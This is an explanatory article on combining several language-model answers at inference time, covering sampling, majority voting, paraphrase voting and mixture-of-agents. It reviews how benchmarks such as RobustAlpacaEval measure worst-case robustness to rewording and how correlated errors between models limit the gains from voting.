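# Combining several model answers at inference time to make language models more robust

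## What it means to combine several answers, and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a program that continues a text, and a chatbot answers a question by continuing it with a reply. Most products run the model once per question and show the user the result. A developer can also run it several times and keep one of the answers, have a model merge them, or have a model criticise and rewrite an answer. Researchers call these inference-time methods because they act while the model is answering (inference) and don't change its weights, the numbers set during training.

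A language model can answer a question well and then answer it badly after a small change of phrasing, or simply on a second attempt. Interest in combining several answers comes from this inconsistency. Benchmarks usually report an average, which hides the inconsistency, but a user sees one answer. The main question about any combining method is therefore whether it improves the worst answer a user can get or only the average one.

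### Sampling, drafts and aggregators

Suppose a user asks a model whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" is spam. The model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% as the first word of its reply, temperature 1 leaves these figures unchanged, temperature 0.5 changes them to 84% and 16%, and temperature 2 changes them to 60% and 40%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

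In four runs at temperature 1, the model might then label the email spam three times, each for a somewhat different reason, and legitimate once. Each complete answer is a draft, and the model that wrote it is a proposer. A system can use one proposer four times or four different proposers once each. The aggregator is the model that reads the drafts and returns the final answer. It may be the same model as a proposer, given a different instruction.

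Selecting means returning one draft unchanged. When the drafts give verdicts, a program can count them and return the most common one (a majority vote). When they are essays or emails, which a program can't tally, the aggregator can pick the draft most consistent with the rest, a method called Universal Self-Consistency. In synthesis, the aggregator writes a new answer from the drafts, perhaps using the best reason from each. Mixture-of-agents does this over several layers of models. Revision needs only one draft, which a model criticises and rewrites, sometimes for several rounds, as in self-refinement. The quality of a selected answer always falls within the range of the drafts. A model that writes a new answer has no such limits. It may correct an error that all the drafts share, or copy an error from one bad draft into an answer that would otherwise have been right.

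The backbone is the underlying model to which a developer applies these methods. The usual alternative to combining answers is to fine-tune the backbone, which means training its weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example questions with good answers. Fine-tuning costs money once, while combining answers requires extra computation on every question.

### What robustness can mean

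Researchers use the word "robustness" for several properties, and a model can have one without the others. A model is stable across wordings if it answers equally well when different people phrase the same request differently, and stable across repeated runs if it answers equally well when it receives exactly the same prompt again. Resistance to hostile input concerns text that an attacker has written to make the model fail, such as a prompt that bypasses its safety training or a false draft inserted among the ones an aggregator reads. A model under greedy decoding is almost perfectly stable across runs but may still reverse its answer when the prompt is reworded. The main concern here is stability across wordings, because ordinary users reword requests all the time and cannot know which phrasing suits the model.

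The spam question is a real example of this. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. Given the original instruction, the model answered that the email was likely spam. Given a paraphrase that began by asking it to examine the email topic, it answered that the email did not appear to be spam and listed four reasons, including the good grammar. A judge model scored the first answer 0.9922 out of 1 and the second 0.0005.

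### RobustAlpacaEval

To measure this, Cao and colleagues built a benchmark named RobustAlpacaEval. They started from 100 user requests in TinyAlpacaEval, a condensed version of a standard test of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people then reviewed and corrected every one so that it kept the meaning and read like something a person would write. The wordings differ so much that turning one into another takes, on average, word edits amounting to 72% of their length. Earlier tests had mostly reworded a general instruction that many test items shared, such as "act as a customer service representative". Cao and colleagues reworded the whole request, since real users do not separate the general instruction from the details. They left out typos and scrambled sentences, reasoning that a defective prompt can be expected to get a poorer answer.

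The model under test answers all eleven wordings of a request. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo in the original study, compares each answer with a reference answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. A score of 0.5 means parity with the reference. Write p(q, i) for this probability on question q under wording i, with i = 0 for the original wording and i = 1 to 10 for the paraphrases. Then, usually as percentages:

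- original win-rate = the mean over q of p(q, 0)
- worst win-rate = the mean over q of minᵢ p(q, i)
- best win-rate = the mean over q of maxᵢ p(q, i)
- average win-rate = the mean over both q and i of p(q, i)

The worst win-rate takes the lowest score among the eleven phrasings of each question, then averages those scores over all questions. It is the score a user would get by happening to choose the least favourable phrasing every time, so it is lower than the score of any real user who draws phrasings at random. Because it is an average, scores on individual questions can be lower still, and a model with a worst win-rate of 20 could score zero on most questions.

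| Model | Worst | Average | Best | Original | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 | 32.23 | 15.61 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 | 29.57 | 19.07 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 | 17.46 | 12.86 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 | 25.61 | 13.32 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 | 27.48 | 16.25 |
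| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 | 16.32 | 11.78 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 | 24.56 | 14.60 |

Llama-2-70b-chat had the highest worst win-rate of the seven models. Its win-rate against the reference was 54.86% with the most favorable wording of each request, 29.18% on average, and 9.38% with the least favorable wording. Meta released this model in July 2023, so its scores show how the measure behaves but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

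Cao and colleagues concluded from the table that larger models answer better but are not more robust, since the standard deviation across wordings did not shrink between the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This inference is weaker than it looks because scores cannot fall below zero, so a model averaging 15 has less room to vary than one averaging 30. Cao and colleagues also tried remedies, including a vote across wordings, with mixed results.

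Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) uses the same 100 requests and four win-rates, but its judge is GPT-4o-mini and its reference answers come from GPT-4, so the same worst win-rate can reflect different performance in the two papers.

### Wording sensitivity in newer models

The models in the table are too outdated to deploy today, but newer models can also lose accuracy when the wording of a question changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with open Llama and Qwen models, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o paraphrased the questions in three ways (changing the vocabulary, changing the syntax, or without any rule), and the researchers measured how far accuracy fell from the original to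 the worst of the three. The average fall was 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5, which ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. Five of the six open models lost less than one point. Typos, stray spaces and other damage to individual words lowered accuracy more, by 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5.

Losses of this size look trivial beside the 45 points between best and worst for Llama-2-70b-chat, but the two figures measure different things. Romanou and colleagues took the minimum over whole-benchmark accuracies, and in such an average a question that a paraphrase spoils cancels against another that the same paraphrase rescues. RobustAlpacaEval takes the minimum question by question, before anything can cancel. For the question-level picture Romanou and colleagues split the variance of correctness in two. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a question correctly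 under a given version of the prompt and 0 otherwise. Then

Var(Y) = variance, between questions, of the share of versions answered correctly + mean, over questions, of the variance between versions of one question.

The left-hand term of the sum reflects that some questions are hard however they are worded. The right-hand term reflects answers that flip when only the surface of the prompt changes, whether through typos, padding characters or paraphrases. It made up as much as half of the total for some models. Because each prompt ran only once, this share also includes flips that would have happened if the same prompt had been run again, so Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

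Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark answers. Many studies mark multiple-choice questions by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, or by searching the reply for a fixed pattern. A correct answer in an unexpected format then counts as wrong, and rewording the prompt changes the format. The team tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. With probability-based marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a judge model marked Gemma-2's answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) similarly finds that accepting several phrasings of each answer option narrows the gaps in measured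 scores between English and Spanish versions of the tests.

This is a strong objection to much of the older literature, but it has less force against RobustAlpacaEval, which used a judge from the start. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. Even with careful marking and greedy decoding, every template led to the same verdict on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Overall accuracy was steady because the verdicts changed in both directions, but that does not help a person with one question to ask.

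The largest recent data set, from *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness as *Brittlebench*. It contains 12,000 instructions in eleven versions each. The model Qwen-plus answered them, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a high mean score had scores that varied little between versions (R² = 0.70 in a linear fit), which Xie, Liang and colleagues call a scaling law of stability. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because eleven scores near the ceiling cannot differ much, and one failure both lowers the mean and widens the spread. Some versions also add irrelevant background or deliberate vagueness, so not all eleven ask quite the same thing. Qwen-plus answered each version only once, so the effect of changing the version cannot be separated from the variation between repeated answers to the same version.

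### Why a minimum needs a baseline

The lowest of a set of numbers tends to fall as more numbers are added. Cao and colleagues show this for Llama-2-70b-chat by computing its worst and best win-rates over every subset of the eleven wordings. The right-hand columns below show the result of pure chance, where wording has no effect and each win probability is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The expected minimum of n such numbers is 1/(n + 1), and the expected maximum is n/(n + 1).

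| Wordings | Worst, Llama-2-70b-chat | Best, Llama-2-70b-chat | Worst, pure chance | Best, pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| 6 | 12.85 | 49.42 | 14.3 | 85.7 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 8.3 | 91.7 |

The chance columns show that a worst score of 1/12 and a best score of 11/12 can arise even when no wording is better than any other. They do not model Llama, because real win probabilities are not uniform. Still, a low minimum alone is not evidence of sensitivity to wording, and it cannot be interpreted without knowing how many wordings were tested. Cao and colleagues chose ten paraphrases because the curve flattens, although the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score from 9.93 to 9.38.

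The same point applies to the spam example. If the model answers "no" on 30% of runs whatever the phrasing, the probability of at least one "no" in eleven runs is 1 − 0.7¹¹, or 98%. A tester who tried eleven paraphrases would almost certainly find one that appears to break the model.

Measurements with the prompt wording held fixed confirm the effect is large in practice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, sampled many solutions to the same mathematics prompts and kept the worst one for each prompt. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method, the worst score averaged 20.6 with eight samples, 17.4 with sixteen and 13.4 with thirty-two.

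The share of variation in ordinary use that comes from this kind of luck depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between runs of one model on one prompt explained 10.6% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 33.7% of the variance in their number. Differences between prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in originality and 4.2% of the variance in number. Several of the prompts used different strategies, such as assigning the model a creative persona, so rewording alone probably explains less than 36.4% of the variance in originality. Haase and colleagues point out that these sources of variation can't be separated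 with only one run per prompt.

In RobustAlpacaEval, some of the spread comes from the wordings themselves. Cao and colleagues ranked the eleven wordings of each question by score, separately for each model, and used Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all rankings are identical, to measure how closely the models' rankings agreed. The seven models in the study averaged 0.238, whereas random rankings would average 1/7, or 0.14. Sampling luck would not make separate models agree, so certain wordings must be worse for models in general. But the agreement is only modestly above chance. The three Llama models had the same worst wording on 2% of questions, against 0.8% for random rankings, and the two Gemma models on 13%, against 9%.

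Agreement between models cannot reveal a phrasing that only one of them handles badly. Cao and colleagues looked for such phrasings too, and found that neither the probability a model assigns to a prompt nor its internal activations predicted which wording would do badly. When asked to choose between the best and worst wording of a request, Llama-2-70b-chat picked the better one 58.92% of the time, and the other three models tested were close to 50%. These results could arise because luck decided most of the ranking or because each model has real quirks that these tests cannot detect, and one run per wording is not enough to tell which.

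How to interpret differences in scores between wordings depends on the decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so the differences are ones that users would encounter, apart from any inconsistency in the judge. Haase and colleagues note that batching and rounding on graphics processors can still change the output at temperature 0. Under sampling, an unknown part of the spread is due to chance. Cao and colleagues do not state a temperature, a decoding method or a number of runs per wording, and they report no error bars. A discrepancy in the later paper by Fu and Barez suggests that the uncertainty is considerable. They report the worst win-rate of their own training method on Llama-3-8b as 1.99 in their main comparison and 4.98 in a follow-up experiment on the same benchmark, without explaining the difference. That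 difference is about three points, and the improvement they claim over ordinary fine-tuning is between half a point and four points.

A tester can largely separate the effect of rewording from luck by running one wording repeatedly. For a benchmark with eleven wordings, the tester sends the original wording eleven times, takes the lowest score for each question and averages over questions. If the result were 12 with the wording fixed and 9 with eleven wordings, rewording would account for about three points and the rest of the drop below the average would be luck. For 100 questions, this requires 1,100 more answers, each of which must be judged. If the system combines drafts, each run must go through the whole system, including the aggregator. With more computation, the tester can instead run every wording several times, use half of the runs to pick the worst wording and score that wording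 on the other half, so that the same unlucky run can't affect both the choice of wording and its score.

The paraphrases also need checking, because a single faulty one can set the minimum score. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, the best of three paraphrasing models kept the meaning in 96% of its rewordings. At that rate, if errors are independent, about a third of questions with ten paraphrases would have at least one that asks something else, and a model's faithful answer to it could get the lowest score of the set. Human review of every paraphrase, as in RobustAlpacaEval, guards against this.

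The baseline also helps system builders decide what kind of drafts to collect. If the worst answers come from random variation between runs, more samples of the same wording will usually include a good one that the aggregator can use. But if a phrasing misleads the model on every run, more samples of it will repeat the same mistake.

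## Producing the drafts: more samples, more wordings or more models

Combining drafts helps only if they differ, so the first design decision is how to make them differ. Repeated samples of one prompt are the easiest to produce, but they protect only against an unlucky sample. Rewording the prompt can also protect against a misleading phrasing, and a second model can help with questions that the first one gets wrong however they are worded. Each method helps less when the drafts tend to fail on the same questions.

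### How a vote changes the odds

Majority voting is the easiest method to analyse. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of n drafts is right with probability p, independently of the others. If n is odd, then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n drafts are right.

| Drafts | Majority right, p = 0.6 | Majority right, p = 0.4 |
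|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The left-hand results illustrate Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the voters are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, choose between exactly two answers and don't influence one another. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. If each voter is instead wrong more often than right, the probability falls towards 0.

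A vote can therefore help one user and hurt another who asks the same question in different words. Suppose ten of a question's eleven wordings each lead to the right answer with probability 0.62, and the eleventh with probability 0.4. A system that samples nine answers to the user's wording and returns the majority answer will be right 77% of the time on the first ten wordings. On the eleventh, it will be right 27% of the time, down from 40% for a single answer. The average over all eleven wordings still rises from 60% to 73%.

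Suppose the system picks one of the eleven wordings at random for each draft. Each draft is then right with the average probability, 0.6, and the majority is right 73% of the time whichever wording the user typed. Average accuracy is about the same as before, but the worst case rises from 27% to 73%. Users who typed a good wording lose four percentage points. This trade is only worthwhile if the average probability is above one half. On a question that most wordings get wrong, the drafts from those wordings will outvote the correct ones, even for a user whose own wording would have produced the right answer.

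With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split. Suppose one wording produces the right answer 40% of the time, wrong answer X 50% and wrong answer Y 10%, while another also produces the right answer 40% of the time, but X 10% and Y 50%. A vote over many drafts from either wording alone picks a wrong answer. If half of the drafts come from each wording, the right answer gets 40% of the votes and the wrong ones get 30% each. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which pooling two models corrects the vote in this way, and the same algebra applies to two wordings.

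### When drafts fail together

For repeated samples of one prompt, the independence assumption holds on any single question, because the software draws each answer separately. But it fails across a set of questions, because a model tends to get the same ones wrong every time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, on two-answer questions, the share that a very large vote gets wrong approaches the share on which a single draft has less than an even chance of being right. If a model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%.

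Real models can come close to this extreme. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. Each model judged every item three times at temperature 0.7. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between errors by treating each verdict as the result of applying a cut-off to a hidden continuous score. The correlation between samples from the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples lowered expected loss, a measure of mistakes weighted by their severity, by only 0.001 on average. Resampling helped somewhat more in experiments by Chen, Xun and colleagues, whose models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On the mathematics test MathBench, a vote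 over 16 samples raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 72.7% to 75.3% and that of GPT-4o mini from 71.7% to 72.7%.

A standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. Let ρ be the average correlation between one draft's being right and another's, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are always right or wrong together. Then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

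The formula comes from the variance of the share of correct votes. For independent drafts this variance is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. When drafts have correlation ρ, it is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out. The effective number n_eff is the number of independent drafts that would have the same variance. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand drafts are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

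*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for the accuracy of such a vote, Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/n_eff)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For drafts that are each right 60% of the time, it gives these results:

| Correlation | Effective votes, 9 drafts | Majority right, 9 drafts | Effective votes, 99 drafts | Majority right, 99 drafts |
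|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 73% | 99 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 68% | 9.2 | 73% |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 62% | 2.5 | 63% |

At a correlation of 0.39, ninety extra drafts add about one point. A correlation that high is realistic even for drafts from different companies' models, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families.

### Rewording the question

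Cao and colleagues tested a vote across wordings on their benchmark of reworded requests, RobustAlpacaEval. Their method averages probabilities while the model writes a single answer, so it doesn't need complete drafts or an aggregator. If X is the set of wordings and yᵢ the i-th token of the answer, then

P(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) = the mean over x in X of P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The model reads each wording of the prompt separately, followed by the answer so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gives the word "likely" a probability of 0.9 after one wording and 0.2 after another, the average for those two is 0.55. The software chooses the next token from the averaged probabilities, adds it to the answer after every wording, and repeats this until the answer is complete. This takes several times the computation of an ordinary answer. It also requires access to the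 model's full probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

How closely averaging the probabilities resembles a vote depends on the decoding method. For a one-word answer, greedy decoding picks the word that would win a vote with an unlimited number of drafts. Sampling instead picks each word with its average probability, so it loses the advantage of voting.

| Model | Unaided worst | Unaided average | Original wording | Voting | Voting minus worst | Voting minus average |
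|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.42 | 19.52 | 25.61 | 22.35 | +16.93 | +2.83 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.83 | 23.97 | 27.48 | 17.26 | +12.43 | −6.71 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 | 29.18 | 32.23 | 31.36 | +21.98 | +2.18 |

Voting produces one answer per question and assigns it to all the wordings, so the worst, average and best win-rates are equal by construction. The same is true of any method that gives every user the same answer. If a system picked one of the eleven wordings at random and showed every user the answer to that, the expected worst win-rate for Llama-2-70b-chat would be 29.18, almost 20 points above the unaided worst, although no answer had improved. Cao and colleagues present the increase in the worst win-rate as a success, and recommend voting where the lower bound of performance matters.

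The comparison with the unaided average removes this effect. Against that average, voting gained two or three points on two models and lost almost seven on the third, for a mean change of −0.57. With 100 questions and no error bars, the small gains could be chance. Voting also scored below the original wording on all three models, though a deployed system can't use that wording because it doesn't know how someone else would have put the question. The table is good evidence that a shared answer removes the differences between users, but weak evidence that averaging probabilities produces better answers.

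A deployed system would not treat all wordings equally either. It receives one wording and must generate the others, so two users who phrase a question differently will trigger different paraphrases and may get different answers. A fair test would run the whole system, including the paraphrasing step, on each of the eleven wordings. In the original test, the voting method used the benchmark's human-checked paraphrases, which a small model wouldn't have in use. When Cao and colleagues had the Llama models rewrite the requests themselves and answer the rewritten versions, the average win-rate fell by 10 to 14 points.

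Even a strong model can paraphrase badly if it lacks context. In an example from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misread the incomplete opening of a survey question, and none of its five rewordings fitted the survey's answer options. When the prompt included the options, all five kept the intended meaning. A misreading at this stage is especially harmful because it affects every reworded draft, so a vote among them will return a wrong answer with apparent agreement. Keeping the user's own wording in the set at least gives the aggregator one draft unaffected by the misreading.

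Paraphrases can also be too similar. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 machine-written paraphrases, two for each of 200 questions, sampled at temperature 0.8. The numbers in the questions rarely changed, but for 138 of the 200 questions the two paraphrases were identical. Drafts produced from identical paraphrases are only repeated samples of one new wording. Requesting all the rewordings in a single prompt should avoid most duplicates, since the model then has its earlier rewordings in context.

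A system can also keep the question the same and vary the instructions around it. In *Dipper*, Lau, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a small mathematics model, with 1.5 billion parameters, seven different instructions on how to reason and tested it on competition problems from the MATH benchmark. A vote over seven samples with no added instruction was right on 55.76% of problems. Accuracy rose to 56.55% when all seven samples used the same instruction, averaged over the seven instructions, and to 57.31% when each sample used a different one. About half of the 1.55-point gain therefore came from adding an instruction, and the other half from mixing them. Mixing also helps when nobody knows beforehand which instruction works best, because the system doesn't depend on a single guess.

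Lau and colleagues then had GPT-4o write 200 candidate instructions and automatically selected a subset, favouring instructions that scored well on a small set of solved problems and differed from one another in meaning. With nine drafts, accuracy was close to ten points higher than with a single answer, though much of this gain comes from voting itself.

Changing other parts of the input can work similarly. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. All three use the same model but give it different material, such as a fixed set of examples. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any classifier alone. Like the gains in *Dipper*, this is an improvement in average accuracy, and it doesn't show whether voting also helps with the worst wording of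 a request.

### Several models or one

Using several models seems likely to produce more varied mistakes, but it usually means accepting drafts from weaker models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this tradeoff in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, using the mixture-of-agents method, where an aggregator model writes a new answer from several drafts. In the mixed version, six open models from 2024 wrote one draft each. In the single-model version, Self-MoA, the strongest of the six, WizardLM-2-8x22B, wrote all six drafts. Both versions used Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the aggregator. They were compared on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with reference answers from GPT-4. After correction for answer length, Self-MoA had a win rate of 65.7% and the mixed version 59.1%.

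Answering alone, WizardLM scored 53.1, while the six models averaged 37.3. The aggregator given mixed drafts thus received much poorer ones but finished only 6.6 points behind, which suggests that the drafts' variety made up for part of the difference. The original mixture-of-agents study had instead found that several proposers beat one. That study didn't name its single proposer, so Li and colleagues suspect it was a weaker model.

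To separate quality from variety, Li and colleagues ran over 200 experiments with three smaller models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They varied the mix of six drafts and the sampling temperature, which gave about 70 combinations on each of three benchmarks. Quality, q, was the average accuracy of the proposers. Diversity, d, was the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains. For each benchmark they fitted the accuracy of the combined answer, t, as

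t = αq + βd + γ

with q and d rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation.

| Benchmark | Points per unit of quality (α) | Points per unit of diversity (β) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.56 | 1.84 | 0.77 |
| CRUX (reasoning about code) | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.72 | 2.84 | 0.76 |

The coefficients for quality and diversity are both positive on every benchmark, so diversity helps when quality is equal. Quality matters more, and the best results came from combinations with high quality and fairly low diversity.

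Mixing models scored higher in a few cases where no single model was clearly the best. On a blend of all three benchmarks, three drafts from the mathematics model and three from the coding model scored 60.04, against 59.69 for six drafts from the coding model, the best single model overall. In a separate test on MMLU, Li and colleagues combined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, which score almost the same when used alone. Six Llama drafts scored 71.27%, six Qwen drafts 69.01% and three of each 70.73%. A developer who doesn't know which model is better can therefore mix them and score only about half a point below the better choice, without risking the worse one. This is an advantage over Self-MoA, which requires the developer to know the best proposer in advance. Li and colleagues chose theirs using scores on the same benchmark they then used for the comparison.

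Chen, Xun and colleagues found a much larger benefit from mixing models, using a vote instead of a written synthesis. Their method, ModelSwitch, divides a fixed number of samples equally between the models. It queries the strongest model first and stops if all of that model's samples agree. Otherwise it samples the next model and takes a vote that gives more weight to consistent models and to those with a better record. With at most 16 samples from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, it reached 79.7% on MathBench, compared with 75.3% for the better model alone with the same budget. Early stopping saved about a third of the samples on average.

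Chen, Xun and colleagues also report that ModelSwitch scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, compared with 53% for the best single model, but ModelSwitch had a budget of 15 samples and the single model gave only one answer. With the same 15-sample budget, mixture-of-agents scored 52.6%. The researchers attribute the weak results of methods in which models read one another's answers partly to errors spreading between models. Part of the disagreement with Li and colleagues may therefore come from how the answers are combined. The choice of models probably matters too, since ModelSwitch works best with a few models of comparable ability, whereas Self-MoA's largest win was over a mixture of models that varied widely in ability.

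Even models of comparable ability need to make different mistakes for mixing to help, and often they don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even across companies, which suggests that mixing helps less as models improve.

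Kohli's panel of nine models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judged how two short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. On the main test set, the panel's vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best member and an average of 67.5% across all nine. On two other test sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified the best member from the same items, so a developer who had to choose a model in advance might do worse. The panel is reasonable protection against choosing a poor model, but it isn't reliably more accurate than a good model used alone.

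Agreement among such models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If votes are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes on a two-answer question is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of fourteen voters, each right 70% of the time, whose majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the split is eight to six. By the same formula, a unanimous panel of nine should almost never be wrong, but Kohli's panel was wrong on about 9% of the 319 items, out of 1,000, on which it was unanimous.

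Some of this could come from poor weighting of the votes. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that equal weights are optimal when the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent given the right answer. If accuracies differ, the optimal weight for a model with accuracy x on a question with K options is ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). On a two-option question, a model that is right 90% of the time then outvotes two that are right 70% of the time, but not three. This weighting improves a vote when the errors are independent, but it can't make up for correlated errors. Accuracy weighting and another established method closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and nine independent voters, even with access to the correct labels.

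Li and Hai's more recent results are similar. They estimated an error correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different families, lower than between samples of one model. For models that are right half the time, 0.6 on their scale corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.41, close to Kohli's 0.39. They also derived the error rate that remains when infinitely many models vote, Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is the accuracy of each model and ρ is the correlation on their scale. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, voting lowers the error rate from 20% to about 14%.

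In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper presents as knowledge that voting fails to recover. That figure overstates what a better aggregator could gain, because at least one of fifteen models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

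Since the average overlap is high but varies from one pair of models to another, a developer should measure it before paying for a second model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable measure. The developer runs both models several times on questions with known answers, pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, and discards the pairs in which both are right. The measure is the share of the remaining pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. A low share means that the second model is often right where the first is wrong, or at least wrong in a different way. The same calculation works for two wordings of a prompt sent to one model, where a high share means that the extra drafts will add little.

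## Picking one draft by majority vote or by asking the model

Majority voting and Universal Self-Consistency both return one draft unchanged, on the assumption that the answer most drafts agree on is probably right.

### Counting the answers

Majority voting for language models goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who named it self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their prompt contains a few worked problems, so the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 18". The software samples many such replies at a temperature above zero. A parser then extracts the final answer from each reply and ignores the reasoning. If aᵢ is the answer in draft i of m drafts, the system returns

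argmaxₐ Σ 1(aᵢ = a), summed over i from 1 to m,

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if draft i gives answer a and 0 otherwise. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A vote over 40 drafts raised this to 74.4%. Wang, Wei and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the draft's text, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%. The probabilities were so close together that the weights hardly affected the count.

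Voting also works for programs. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the system runs all the generated programs on the same inputs, groups those that produce the same outputs and returns one from the largest group.

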